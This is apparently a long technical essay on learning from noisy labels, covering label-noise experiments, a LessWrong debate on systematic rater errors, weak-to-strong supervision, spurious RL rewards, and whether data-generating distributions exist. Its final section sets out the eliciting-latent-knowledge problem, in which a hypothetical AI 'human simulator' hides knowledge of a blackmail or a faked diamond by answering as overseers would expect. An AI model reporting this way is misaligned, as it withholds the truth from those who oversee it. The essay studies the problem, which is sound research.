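1. Use d parameters to turn each input into a single number z, chosen so that no two inputs get the same number. Sort the inputs so that z₁ < z₂ < … < zₙ.
2. Create n hidden units. Unit j outputs max(z − bⱼ, 0), with its threshold bⱼ just below zⱼ. The first input then activates only the first unit, the second input activates the first two, and so on.
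3. Set the n output weights in order. The first weight makes the first label right, the second makes the second label right without disturbing the first, and this continues to the end.

About 103,000 parameters are enough for a network to fit any set of labels on the CIFAR-10 training images, each of which consists of 3,072 numbers. Perfect agreement with the training labels is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything about the images.

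This was a puzzle for learning theory, which traditionally explained success on new data by the simplicity of the rules a learner could choose from. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that networks limited to simple rules would fail to fit random labels. These networks do fit them, so they aren't limited to simple rules, yet they do well on new images when trained on real labels. Techniques for discouraging complicated solutions explain little of this success. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the two they were using, the Inception network's accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

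A network trained on random labels can still learn from the images themselves. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that trained first on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on other images from the same collection. In some settings the first stage helped, because the weights had adapted to the main ways in which the images vary, but in others it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised in the first task.

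### Patterns first, mistakes later

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every label, but they made more errors on test images as the share of random labels grew. By the end of training, such a network behaves rather like a program that copies the label of the most similar training image. If 40% of labels are wrong, copying gives an accuracy of about 60% at best, and if 80% are wrong, about 20%. Hu and Ma's results for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 were close to both figures.

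The same networks are often more accurate earlier in training. In 2017 Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that when a network trains on partly mislabelled data, its accuracy on correctly labelled images first rises and then falls as it memorises the mistakes. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first.

In 2020 Sheng Liu and colleagues proved that this can happen even in a linear model with two classes. Suppose 40 of 100 images of one class are mislabelled. With the usual loss, each image pushes the model towards its own label with a force equal to the probability the model currently gives the other label. If the model gives the true class probability p, that force is 1 − p for a correctly labelled image and p for a mislabelled one.

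- At the start p is 0.5. The correct labels push with a total force of 60 · 0.5 = 30 and the wrong ones with 40 · 0.5 = 20, so the model moves towards the truth.
- When p reaches 0.6, the forces are 60 · 0.4 = 24 and 40 · 0.6 = 24. The features that all 100 images share can't reduce the loss any further.
- The model can still reduce it by using peculiarities of single images, such as an odd background. This is how it comes to fit the 40 wrong labels.

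At p = 0.6 the model's top choice is right for all 100 images, including the 40 whose labels are wrong. Liu's group used this to improve training by keeping a running average of the network's predictions and penalising later predictions that departed from it. The early predictions thus served as a second set of labels.

The argument holds only if the mistakes are irregular. If annotators mislabel every picture with snow in it, the mistakes follow a simple pattern, which the network may learn as early as any other. In experiments from 2020, Lu Jiang and colleagues found that networks did not always learn the correct patterns first when the mislabelled images came from web searches. This may be because an image that turns up in the wrong search usually has something in common with the right ones.

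### A hundred noisy labels for every clean one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept each training image with its correct label and added α copies of it, each with a label drawn at random from all the classes. Some of the random labels were correct by chance, so with ten classes and α = 100, an image has on average 11 correct labels out of 101 and 10 for each wrong class.

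The table shows the highest noise level for each dataset. The shares of labels follow from the design, and the researchers measured accuracy on clean test images.

| Dataset and network | Noisy labels per clean one | Correct labels | Each wrong label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional network | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 101-layer residual network | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
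| ImageNet, 18-layer residual network | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (correct class among the top five) |

The MNIST result makes sense if the network combines labels across images of the same digit. The most common of a single image's 101 labels would be right only about 16% of the time, because the correct label leads each wrong one by only about 11 to 10 on average, and chance often erases that lead. But MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. Together, the images of 1s have about 66,000 labels of "1" and 60,000 of each other digit, a lead too large to be luck. A network that treats the 1s as one group can therefore find the right answer for all of them.

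Counting labels also gives an estimate of how much data this takes. With m clean labels in a group of similar images, the correct label leads each wrong one by m on average, and this lead varies by chance by about √(0.2 · αm). To keep the ratio of the average lead to this variation constant, m must grow in proportion to α. In the experiments, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels for 90% accuracy at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. Across all the noise levels, the number of clean labels needed grew slightly faster than α.

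If someone tested the MNIST network on new labels from the same noisy procedure, it would score about 10.8%, hardly better than chance. No classifier could score above 10.9% on those labels. The best way to guess a label is to choose the most common one, which here is the true digit, so a network that recognizes digits well is also close to the best possible predictor of the recorded labels. The network is much better at recognizing digits than its score suggests, but this doesn't refute the view that the recorded labels are the ground truth.

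*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks trained on partly wrong labels approach the best possible accuracy on true labels as the data grows. This holds if the mistakes are spread evenly over K classes and fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong.

Two details of the 2017 experiments probably helped the networks. First, a network can't memorise all the labels of an image that has 101 conflicting ones, although a smaller test in which every noisy label had its own image gave nearly the same results. Second, Rolnick and colleagues trained each network with four different learning rates and kept the best. They appear to have chosen it by accuracy on clean labels, which a developer with only noisy labels could not do.

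Real mistakes are rarely uniform, so they also tested structured noise on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. They gradually made one wrong label more common than the others, until it was as common as the correct label. In one version this label was the digit most easily confused with the true one, in another the least easily confused, and in a third a random digit. In all three, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than the favoured wrong one. When the two were equally common, accuracy dropped to around 50%.

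### A dispute about systematic errors

These results became evidence in an argument about AI safety. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns their ratings perfectly will also learn these errors, because predicting a rater's answers accurately requires predicting the rater's mistakes.

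Zack M. Davis took up the question in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong. One of its two characters, Simplicia, cites the MNIST experiment with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. Simplicia asks why biased ratings should then lead to disaster and not just to slightly worse performance, but isn't sure that the experiment applies to future AI systems. (The dialogue at first mentioned twenty *wrong* labels for each correct one. That is impossible with ten classes if the correct label is the most common, because nine wrong labels can then outnumber it by at most nine to one.)

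In the comments under the dialogue, one reader took the experiments as evidence that such errors are not obviously fatal, since networks did well under several patterns of noise, including noise biased towards easily confused classes. A second reader thought the details supported Yudkowsky, because the correct label had never been less common than a wrong one, and accuracy collapsed as soon as the two were tied.

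The second reader explained the results by how accuracy is scored. A network learns a probability for each label, but only its top choice counts. In the earlier example of the 1s and 7s, mislabelling 20% of the 1s changes the probabilities but not the top choice. Accuracy should therefore hardly change while the correct label is more common than the wrong one, fall to about half when they are equally common, and drop to nearly zero when the wrong label is more common.

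The first reader replied that mislabelling a class often, but less than half the time, is also a regular and easily described error. If such errors were as harmful as Yudkowsky suggested, accuracy on MNIST should have fallen steadily as they became more common, and it didn't. The reader also argued that the top-choice explanation predicts too little damage on other data. On ImageNet, accuracy fell well before any wrong label was nearly as common as the correct one. It fell even when the correct label only had to be among the network's top five answers.

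The second point is a good one, because at the highest noise level on ImageNet, the correct label is about 200 times as common as any particular wrong label. In a class with roughly 1,300 training images, the correct label would appear about 1,300 times and each wrong label about 6 times, so anyone who already knew which images belonged together could easily identify the correct one. A third participant suggested that noise makes training less efficient, and asked whether adding it had reduced the amount of clean data. It had not, because Rolnick and colleagues kept the clean examples fixed. But their analysis does support the claim about efficiency. In each training step, the random labels roughly cancel out and leave only a small useful signal, much as if the network were learning from fewer examples at a time. A network that has to discover the visual features of 1,000 classes from such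 a signal may not fully learn them.

So the top-choice explanation also needs an account of how hard learning is, but it still seems right about the main issue. Yudkowsky's argument is most worrying where the raters' most common answer is wrong, and the experiments included no such case. There, the relative signal strength is zero, and the MNIST results give no reason to think a network would find the correct answer anyway.

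Less common errors can also matter if a system learns from scores rather than classes. Suppose one answer deserves 7 out of 10 and another 6.5, and raters give an extra point to any answer that sounds confident. If only the second answer sounds confident, its average rating will be 7.5, and a system that maximises ratings will prefer it. This can happen even if most raters make no gross mistake.

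### Students that outdo their teachers

The same commenters also argued about an experiment in which the wrong labels came from another model. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had small language models supervise large ones. They trained a small model (the teacher) on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model (the student) on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see what it could do. The main measure was the *performance gap recovered*:

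PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the larger model trained on correct labels 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/30 = 50%. A student that only reproduced its teacher's answers would have a PGR of zero.

Students usually beat their teachers, but the margin depended heavily on the task. On 22 language tasks, the PGR was above 20% even when the teacher was much smaller than the student, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. It was about 10%, and rarely above 20%, for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Of the three kinds of task, this last one is the closest to the ratings in the LessWrong dispute.

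Students also copied their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The labels and the student's prior knowledge were the same in both cases, so ordinary training had held the student back a lot.

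In the LessWrong discussion, the second reader tried to estimate how much of the student's remaining error came from imitating the teacher. Using rough numbers from the graphs, this reader assumed that the teacher was right 60% of the time and that the student agreed with 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The student would then get 34% of all questions wrong, made up of 6% that the teacher got right and 28% that the teacher also got wrong. The reader attributed the 28% to learning the teacher's mistakes.

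Another participant objected that some questions are hard for every model. Even a student trained on correct labels would get some of the same questions wrong, so not all of the 28 points can be due to imitation. Measuring the part that is due to imitation requires knowing how the student would have done with correct labels. Larger students also agreed with fewer of the teacher's mistakes, which fits the first reader's more hopeful interpretation. But the objector thought the best reason for caution was that strong students heavily imitated the teacher's errors when those errors were easy to predict.

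In 2025, Marko Medvedev and colleagues proved that a student model trained only on its teacher's labels can become more accurate than the teacher, even without pretraining. Both models were simple networks with a fixed, random first layer, which was much wider in the student. Training had to stop before the student learned to reproduce the teacher's errors.

Yijun Dong and colleagues studied a linear version of the problem, in which the teacher and the student each represent examples by their own set of features. The teacher's random errors in features that both models shared passed to the student in full. The student couldn't express errors in features it lacked as a regular pattern, so they averaged out. About d/N of the variance from those errors remained, where d is the number of the student's features and N is the number of examples the teacher had labelled. With 50 features and 5,000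 examples, that would be about 1%.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues similarly found that student language models gained more when they and their teachers made different kinds of mistakes. Strong models increasingly make the same mistakes, so these gains may shrink.

### Rewards that ignore the answer

Some of the oddest results come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and receives a reward for each. To improve a language model at mathematics, developers usually have it write several solutions to a problem and reward those whose final answer matches the answer key. The training algorithm then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reward serves as a label here, and it can be wrong.

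Some faulty rewards still contain a lot of information. In 2025 Ang Lv and colleagues flipped 40% of the rewards while training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model. Its score on mathematics problems rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% with correct rewards. Right answers earned a reward 60% of the time and wrong ones only 40%, so the algorithm could find the better solutions by averaging, as the image classifiers did.

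The same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with several rewards, some of which were unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Averaging can't explain their results. The table shows the improvement on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Improvement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
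| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve many of these problems. Shao and colleagues noticed that it often wrote computer code as part of its reasoning, and that these solutions were more accurate even though it couldn't run the code. Training raised the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%, even with faulty rewards. They traced the effect of random rewards to a safeguard in the algorithm that limits how far a single update can change a solution's probability. With random rewards, this limit on average reinforces whatever the model already tends to do, which helped Qwen because it already tended to write code. The same rewards often didn't improve models from other families, such as Meta's Llama.

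Some of the improvement may come from recall rather than reasoning. Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of MATH-500 problems, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It never did this on newer problems, so its training data evidently included many of the MATH-500 problems. When Wu and colleagues trained on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

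The two explanations are compatible. In both, training mostly brings out what the model already contains. A higher score after training with faulty labels is therefore poor evidence that the labels were good, or even that the model learned from them.

### Where the extra truth comes from

A network's extra accuracy could come from a majority of correct labels, from a preference for simple patterns, or from knowledge it had before training on the labels. The experiments suggest that all three contribute, in different proportions.

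In the MNIST experiments, the correct label had to be the most common one, and accuracy collapsed when it lost its lead. But a label can only be the most common within some group of images, and the file doesn't record which images belong together. Images could also be grouped by brightness, or each could be put in its own group, which is roughly what a network does when it memorises random labels. The noisy labels help to show which groupings are useful, but the result also depends heavily on the network. With 100 noisy labels for each clean one, the convolutional network reached 91% on MNIST, while a perceptron, a much simpler network without hidden layers, reached about 40% with the same labels, so the difference of about 51 points can't have come from the labels.

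The better network seems to have done well because the patterns it learns easily are also the ones that separate the classes. "Simplicity" is an imprecise name for this advantage, since the perceptron did worse even though its rules are simpler by most measures. Convolutional networks detect the same small shapes anywhere in an image, which suits handwritten digits. The same design would be a handicap on a task where the classes depended on something it handles badly.

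Pretraining can give a model a much better sense of which inputs belong together. A language model pretrained on millions of reviews doesn't need a teacher's labels to connect "dreadful" with "a waste of an evening". The labels may only have to specify the task. This is probably why large students could beat much smaller teachers on language tasks, though Medvedev's result shows that pretraining isn't always necessary. The experiments with random rewards show reliance on prior knowledge most clearly, because the reward had no majority signal and the outcome depended on which model was trained with it.

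None of these sources gives a network an independent way to check what the labels are supposed to mean. One of the LessWrong commenters remarked that a classifier's outputs are only slots that people name. If annotators swapped the names of the 1s and the 7s, a network trained from scratch would swap them too. A pretrained language model might resist a similar swap of "positive" and "negative", because both words appeared in its pretraining data. But it learned them from other people's usage, so if most of its pretraining text on a subject was mistaken, it could just as well resist a correct label.

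## Whether there is a true distribution behind the data

Most of the theorems so far assume that the data come from a probability distribution P. The class posterior, the Bayes classifier and the expected risk are all defined in terms of P, and in one form of the true-label view even the true label is a random draw from P(Y|X). Nobody observes P, and Höltgen and Williamson (2026) argue in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions in the Social World* that it doesn't exist, and that researchers who make predictions about people should stop assuming it even as an idealisation.

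### Two defaults out of three

A true distribution can be understood as the distribution in a complete list of cases. For a bank predicting loan defaults, the list could include every borrower in the country over 20 years. The true P(Y = 1|X = x) would be the share of borrowers with attributes x who default, and the bank's own records would be a sample from the list.

Höltgen and Williamson apply this to a profile with a very high income and otherwise favourable attributes. Suppose only three of the millions of people on the list fit it, and two of them happened to default. The true probability of default would then be 2/3, and a lender who knew it would have to turn such people away, even though defaults generally become rarer as income rises. They think the lender should not want to learn this number. One more borrower with the same profile would change it to 1/2 or 3/4, but the lender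 needs patterns that hold across many borrowers.

The list must also cover both the past borrowers the bank learns from and the future borrowers it lends to. If the two defaults are already in the bank's records, the only remaining borrower with this profile will repay, and a 2/3 chance of default is a bad forecast for that person.

The ratio also depends on who is on the list. With so few people per profile, it could be quite different over ten years than over 20. To illustrate this, Höltgen and Williamson trained pairs of models to predict income from census data in the four largest US states. In each pair, one model was trained on data from 2017 and the other on data from 2014 to 2017. For the tuned models, around 10% of the predictions for 2018 differed by at least 10%, although the two models were about equally accurate. Some of this disagreement may be ordinary estimation error, because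 the second model also had more data.

A probability also depends on which attributes are chosen. A person's risk of lung cancer is usually the share of similar people who get the disease, but "similar" could mean the same age, the same smoking habits or the same diet. With enough attributes, no one else counts as similar. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

Someone who believes in true distributions can reply that 2/3 was never the true probability. It might be 3%, and two of the three borrowers were unlucky. At 3%, about one in 380 groups of three would have two or more defaults, so a list with 10,000 three-person profiles would contain about 26 such groups. This reply answers the example, but it makes the distribution an abstract object rather than a list of people. Even a complete record of everyone who ever borrows might not show whether the figure for this profile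 is 3% or 5%. Höltgen and Williamson see no reason to believe in such an object unless it is needed to explain why learning works.

### Counting draws

The usual explanation is that training data and future data come from the same P, so by the law of large numbers, a rule that does well on many training examples will probably do well on new ones. Höltgen and Williamson replace this with an argument that only counts possibilities, adapted from a 1982 theorem by Vladimir Vapnik:

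1. Take a finite population of l + k cases, each with an input and a label of 0 or 1.
2. Draw l of them without replacement as the training set. The other k are the cases to predict.
3. For each rule α in a class Λ, let v(α) be its error rate on the training set and u′(α) its error rate on the remaining cases.
4. Count the possible draws in which some rule's two error rates differ by more than ε. Their share of all possible draws is μ.

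Suppose a population has six borrowers, three of whom default, and the rule is "nobody defaults". The rule's error on the whole population is 1/2. Of the 20 possible training sets of three, one gives a training error of 0, one gives 1, and the other 18 give 1/3 or 2/3. Misleading draws are much rarer in larger populations. With 1,000 borrowers, 500 defaults and training sets of 500, the training error is between 45% and 55% in more than 99.8% of possible draws. These figures come from counting combinations, so they would hold even if nothing in the world happened by chance.

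The theorem extends this to every rule in the class at once. If k ≥ l > 2/ε, then

μ[sup |u′(α) − v(α)| > ε] < 9 · (2l)ʰ/h! · exp(−ε²l/4),

where the supremum (the largest value, or the limit that the values approach) runs over all rules in Λ. The number h is the *VC dimension* of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For rules that predict default below some income cut-off, h is 1. With 30,000 training cases, at least as many remaining cases and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.004. So in more than 99.6% of draws, no cut-off has a training error more than five percentage points away from its error on the remaining borrowers.

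To prove this, Höltgen and Williamson imagine drawing a second set of l cases from the remainder. If some rule's training error differs from its error on the remainder by more than ε, then its errors on the two sets will differ by more than ε/2 in at least half of the second draws. So they only need to count the ways of splitting 2l cases into two halves. On 2l cases, the rules can produce at most about (2l)ʰ/h! different patterns of answers, up to a constant factor, and for each pattern very few splits make the errors on the two halves differ by more than ε/2.

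This preserves most of classical learning theory. Simple classes of rules still need less data than flexible ones, and empirical risk minimisation still works because training error is close to future error for every rule at once. The right-hand side is the same as in Vapnik's theorem, and the new theorem approaches Vapnik's as k grows without limit. But u′ is an error rate on actual cases instead of an average over a hypothetical distribution.

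But a bank's training set contains only past borrowers, so it isn't a typical draw, and the theorem allows it to be one of the misleading ones. Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge that treating all draws as equally probable is an additional assumption. Dividing borrowers into past and future doesn't justify that assumption, as choosing them by lottery would. Höltgen and Williamson also found that models trained on 2014 income data became less accurate with every later year. The classical theorem has the same gap, since it assumes that next year's borrowers will come from the same P. *No Free Delivery Service* argues more generally that for common tasks in complex social systems, testing on held-out data does not validly measure a model's performance.

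### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

If there are no true probabilities, it is unclear what makes a forecast of "70%" good. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) starts from this problem in forecasts about individuals. A patient survives for five years or doesn't, and nobody can repeat the experiment. With coarse data, "70%" could mean that 70% of similar patients survive, but this interpretation fails when the data include a genome, because every patient is then unique.

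Their alternative is to ask whether anyone can tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the forecasts. Suppose a medical board audits a program that predicts survival. The board receives patient files that contain either the actual outcomes or simulated ones, which a computer generated by tossing a biased coin for each patient, with the program's forecast as the probability of survival. The program passes if the board can't tell which kind it has.

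Formally, let o be patient i's actual outcome and õ the simulated one. A program is *outcome indistinguishable* for a class of tests, with tolerance ε, if every test A in the class satisfies

|Pr[A(i, o) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

For example, a test might output 1 for smokers who died. If they make up 12% of the real files and 8% of the simulated ones, the test shows a difference of four percentage points.

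Dwork and colleagues define four levels of scrutiny. At the first, the board sees only the files. At the second, it also sees the forecast for each patient in them. At the third, it can run the program on patients it chooses, and at the fourth, it can read the code. At the second level, the requirement is roughly equivalent to *multi-calibration*, which means that in each of many groups, about 70% of the people with a forecast of 70% have the predicted outcome.

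A forecast can pass every feasible test without matching any true probability. Suppose that half of a group of patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient computation can tell the two halves apart. A forecast of 50% for everyone will pass every feasible test, although the true probabilities, if there are any, are all 0 or 1.

The board never has to consult true probabilities, but the definition still relies partly on them. It fixes a distribution for "Nature", the source of the patients and their outcomes, and *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes the goal as matching outcomes sampled from "the true probabilities". Höltgen and Williamson object that work on multi-calibration typically assumes an endless supply of people from one stable distribution. Multi-calibration therefore can't guarantee better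 forecasts for someone whose unique profile never appeared in the data.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys methods that do not require a true distribution behind the data. Outcomes arrive one at a time, and an adversary who has seen the forecast may choose them. The forecaster sets each forecast to offset earlier errors. For a suitable set of tests chosen in advance, the average difference between real and simulated results shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, however the outcomes are chosen.

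These guarantees can be easy to achieve. Suppose the only test is whether the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. A forecaster can pass by starting with "no rain" and then predicting for each day whatever happened the day before, since the number of rainy days forecast never differs from the actual number by more than one. In a place where it rains every other day, this forecaster is wrong from the second day on and still passes. Stricter tests would catch this, but someone has to choose them. Perdomo and Recht also stress that the guarantees are about bookkeeping, and that the stability of the data-generating process is a separate assumption.

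### Betting against the forecaster

*A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML, 2026) applies this idea to reliability in general. It treats a forecast as a price. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain should be willing to buy or sell, for 0.50, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. A "Sceptic" tries to make money by trading at these prices.

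The paper distinguishes two requirements for prices. Prices are *internally coherent* if the Sceptic can't combine them into a sure profit, known as a Dutch book. A forecaster who trades the same ticket at both 0.40 and 0.60 fails this requirement, because the Sceptic can buy at 0.40, sell at 0.60 and keep 0.20 whatever the weather. Prices are *externally coherent* if a Sceptic with limited information can't exploit them over time.

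Verma makes a similar argument in the essay *A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, showing that the same forecasts can be reliable relative to one Sceptic and unreliable relative to another, depending on what each knows. Suppose that it rains on 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days, and that the forecaster always says 50%. A Sceptic who knows only the yearly average can't profit systematically. One who knows the season can buy tickets in summer and sell them in winter, for an average profit of 0.30 per ticket. Neither could profit systematically if the forecasts were 80% in summer and 20% in winter, but a Sceptic with a satellite picture still might.

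Verma cautions that although a Sceptic who succeeds refutes the forecaster, one who fails may just be weak. The order of play also matters, since *Predictions as statements and decisions* shows that if the Sceptic must reveal the strategy for each round before hearing the forecast, the forecaster can always keep the Sceptic from gaining anything.

The ICML paper concludes that reliability refers "not to a metaphysical ground truth" but to the class of models, the Sceptic and the realised data. This describes well what a forecaster can demonstrate, but the realised data include a more ordinary ground truth, such as whether it rained, which determines how the bets pay out. If a hospital settled its bets by the labels of the program that misreads negations, a forecaster who was right about every infection could lose money to a Sceptic who knew the program's rules. Outcome indistinguishability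 has the same limitation, because a board that receives wrongly recorded outcomes will approve forecasts that reproduce the errors. Both approaches work without true probabilities but cannot check whether the outcomes were recorded correctly.

### What the idealisation is good for

Höltgen and Williamson accept data-generating distributions for roulette wheels and random number generators, where more information hardly ever improves the forecast. They suggest that many languages may be stable enough too. By the same reasoning, it seems harmless to assume a distribution for the errors of a scanner or labelling program that works the same way every day, as long as the mix of films it receives stays much the same.

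A distribution can also be useful without existing. *It's all in your head* (2026) points to Bruno de Finetti's representation theorem, which connects degrees of belief with chance. Suppose that someone considers the order of an endless series of yes-or-no outcomes irrelevant. Then their probability for any particular series of n outcomes with s yeses must have the form

∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dQ(θ),

exactly as if each outcome were the toss of a coin with an unknown bias θ, and Q described their uncertainty about it. The coin is only a way of organising their beliefs. However, the theorem doesn't say whether order really is irrelevant, and for borrowers before and after a recession it probably isn't.

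Distributions also make some problems easy to state. Suppose that 80% of loan applicants have steady jobs, and that 5% of these default, compared with 30% of the others. The overall default rate is then 10%. If 95% of the people in the bank's file have steady jobs, the default rate in the file will be only 6.25%. P(X), the share of people in each group, differs between the file and the applicants, while P(Y|X), the default rate within each group, stays the same, so reweighting the two groups recovers the 10%. If P(Y|X) changes as well, reweighting is not enough. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, describes models that are accurate under training conditions and then fail in use, a common pattern that these distinctions help to explain.

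Höltgen and Williamson reply that a conditional probability that depends on two or three people can shift almost arbitrarily. This is a good objection for very detailed profiles, but not for two large groups of applicants. The calculation above also works with proportions in two finite populations, and Höltgen and Williamson point to survey statistics for ways to handle biased samples without assuming a distribution. For large groups, then, the two sides could do much the same calculations.

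The disagreement is more about what people infer from the word "true". Austria's public employment service defended a model for allocating job training by saying that its predictions follow "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". Höltgen and Williamson think such language hides the choices that went into a model. They cite work on credit, rearrest and medical data in which models with nearly the best possible average loss commonly gave the same person probabilities that differed by 20–40 percentage points. If each person had a true probability, these differences would show only that some of the models approximated it badly. If there is no true probability, the developers have to justify their choice of model in some other way.

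### Probabilities, causes and outcomes

It would be easy to conclude that without a true distribution there is no ground truth either. That conclusion runs together three claims:

- **A true probability exists.** There is a correct number for the chance that someone with a given profile will default.
- **A causal process exists.** Real events led to each default or repayment, and to each entry in the bank's file.
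- **Each case has a true outcome.** Every borrower either defaulted or did not.

Suppose that nothing happens by chance. Of the three borrowers with the favourable profile, one lost a job and defaulted, one had large medical bills and defaulted, and one repaid, but a clerk recorded a default. The bank can find the clerk's mistake by checking the payments, without knowing any probability. It may also be true that the first borrower would have repaid if the job had lasted. But none of these facts makes 2/3, 3% or any other number the correct probability of default for the profile. Giving each borrower a probability of 0 or 1 would only restate the outcomes. Claims about causes and outcomes can therefore be true even if the profile has no true probability of default.

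Höltgen and Williamson's theorem requires every case to have a label, because its error rates count disagreements with labels. The labels can be true or recorded, but they must be the same kind in the training set and the remaining cases. If a bank trains on the clerk's entries and cares about actual repayments, the theorem does not limit how far apart the two error rates can be.

The true-label view therefore survives with some changes. Its proponents can't define a true label as a draw from P(Y|X), but they can still hold that each film has one. The noise transition matrix becomes a tally, so if annotators recorded 200 of the 1,000 true 1s in a file as 7s, T(1,7) is 0.2 for that file. The class posterior becomes a share of some stated population, which is informative for large groups of similar films but is 0 or 1 for a film unlike any other. The identifiability theorems are affected more,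 because they assume that the developer knows the exact distribution of the recorded labels. Without a true distribution, they describe an idealised limit that no file reaches.

The process view needs less revision because it is already about the events behind the data. The claim about outcomes can also fail for reasons unrelated to probability. For example, it may fail for "offensive" comments if nobody has specified whose reactions count.

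Accuracy can also be defined without a distribution. If a detector is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients a hospital examines next year, it is 90% accurate for those patients. It might be 80% accurate at another hospital, and neither figure would be its "true" accuracy.

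## Whether a model learns the thing labelled or the labeller

A pneumonia detector can learn to recognise the disease or to repeat the labelling program's mistakes. Its accuracy may not show which it has learned, but if the kind of X-ray that the program mislabels became more common, a detector that repeats its mistakes would become less accurate, as would the program. The same question arises for language models, because people ask them about things their trainers could not always check.

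### Alice and the blackmailer

In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), imagined a system that watches a few days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. For training, people answer questions about the later period, and the system learns to give the same answers from the earlier footage.

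To do this well, the system needs a *world-model*, an internal account of what is going on and what will follow from it. Suppose the world-model correctly predicts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, in a way that the people who write the answers would not notice. The system could use this prediction in two ways. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, later named the corresponding models:

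- A *direct translator* puts the contents of the world-model into words. Asked whether anyone is blackmailing Alice, it answers yes.
- A *human simulator* uses the world-model to predict what a person would answer. It answers no.

Wherever people are right, the two models give the same answers, so those examples cannot favour either.

Christiano saw two reasons why training might produce the simulator. First, people make mistakes, and a simulator that predicts those mistakes fits the data better than a translator that contradicts them. Yudkowsky had the same worry about raters with predictable errors. Second, the simulator may be simpler. A good world-model already includes people, so the simulator only has to pick out the moment in it when someone's answer enters the training set, while the translator needs rules for expressing the whole world-model in ordinary language.

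To illustrate this, Christiano supposed that the world-model takes a trillion bits to specify, the translation rules 10,000 and the simulator's pointer 1,000. If each extra bit halves a model's initial probability, the simulator starts out 2^9,000 times as probable as the translator. Training on more correctly answered questions would not reduce this advantage, because both models predict the correct answers equally well. The figures are invented, though, and neural networks may not favour short descriptions in this way.

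Better labels solve only part of the problem. Suppose investigators review extra camera footage, question witnesses and correct the ordinary labellers' mistakes. A simulator of the ordinary labellers would no longer fit the labels, but a simulator of the investigators would fit them perfectly. Christiano guessed that a simulator of the investigators would take 2,000 bits, still far fewer than the translator.

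Christiano proposed reusing the translation rules to offset the complexity they add. Rules for describing the world in words also contain a lot of information about how people talk, so a learner that has to model people anyway could save roughly 10,000 bits by using them. At best this would make the two models equally easy to learn, and Christiano doubted that the details of the proposal would work.

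The simulator has learned everything the translator has about the blackmail, and also how the case will look to the labellers. Like a detector that copies its labelling program, it captures more of the process behind the data but gives the wrong answer. Learning the process is not enough for true answers, because the system also has to report the part that the question is about.

### A diamond that may be fake

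Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu turned this into a research problem in their report for the Alignment Research Center. Their example is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system, the *predictor*, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the building carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake would look fine. But to forecast the video correctly, the predictor must in some form account for the swap.

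*Eliciting latent knowledge* means extracting that information from the predictor. In the basic proposal, developers add a *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in cases that would fool people. A reporter that translates the predictor's internal state and one that simulates a person's answers would both give the right answers in training.

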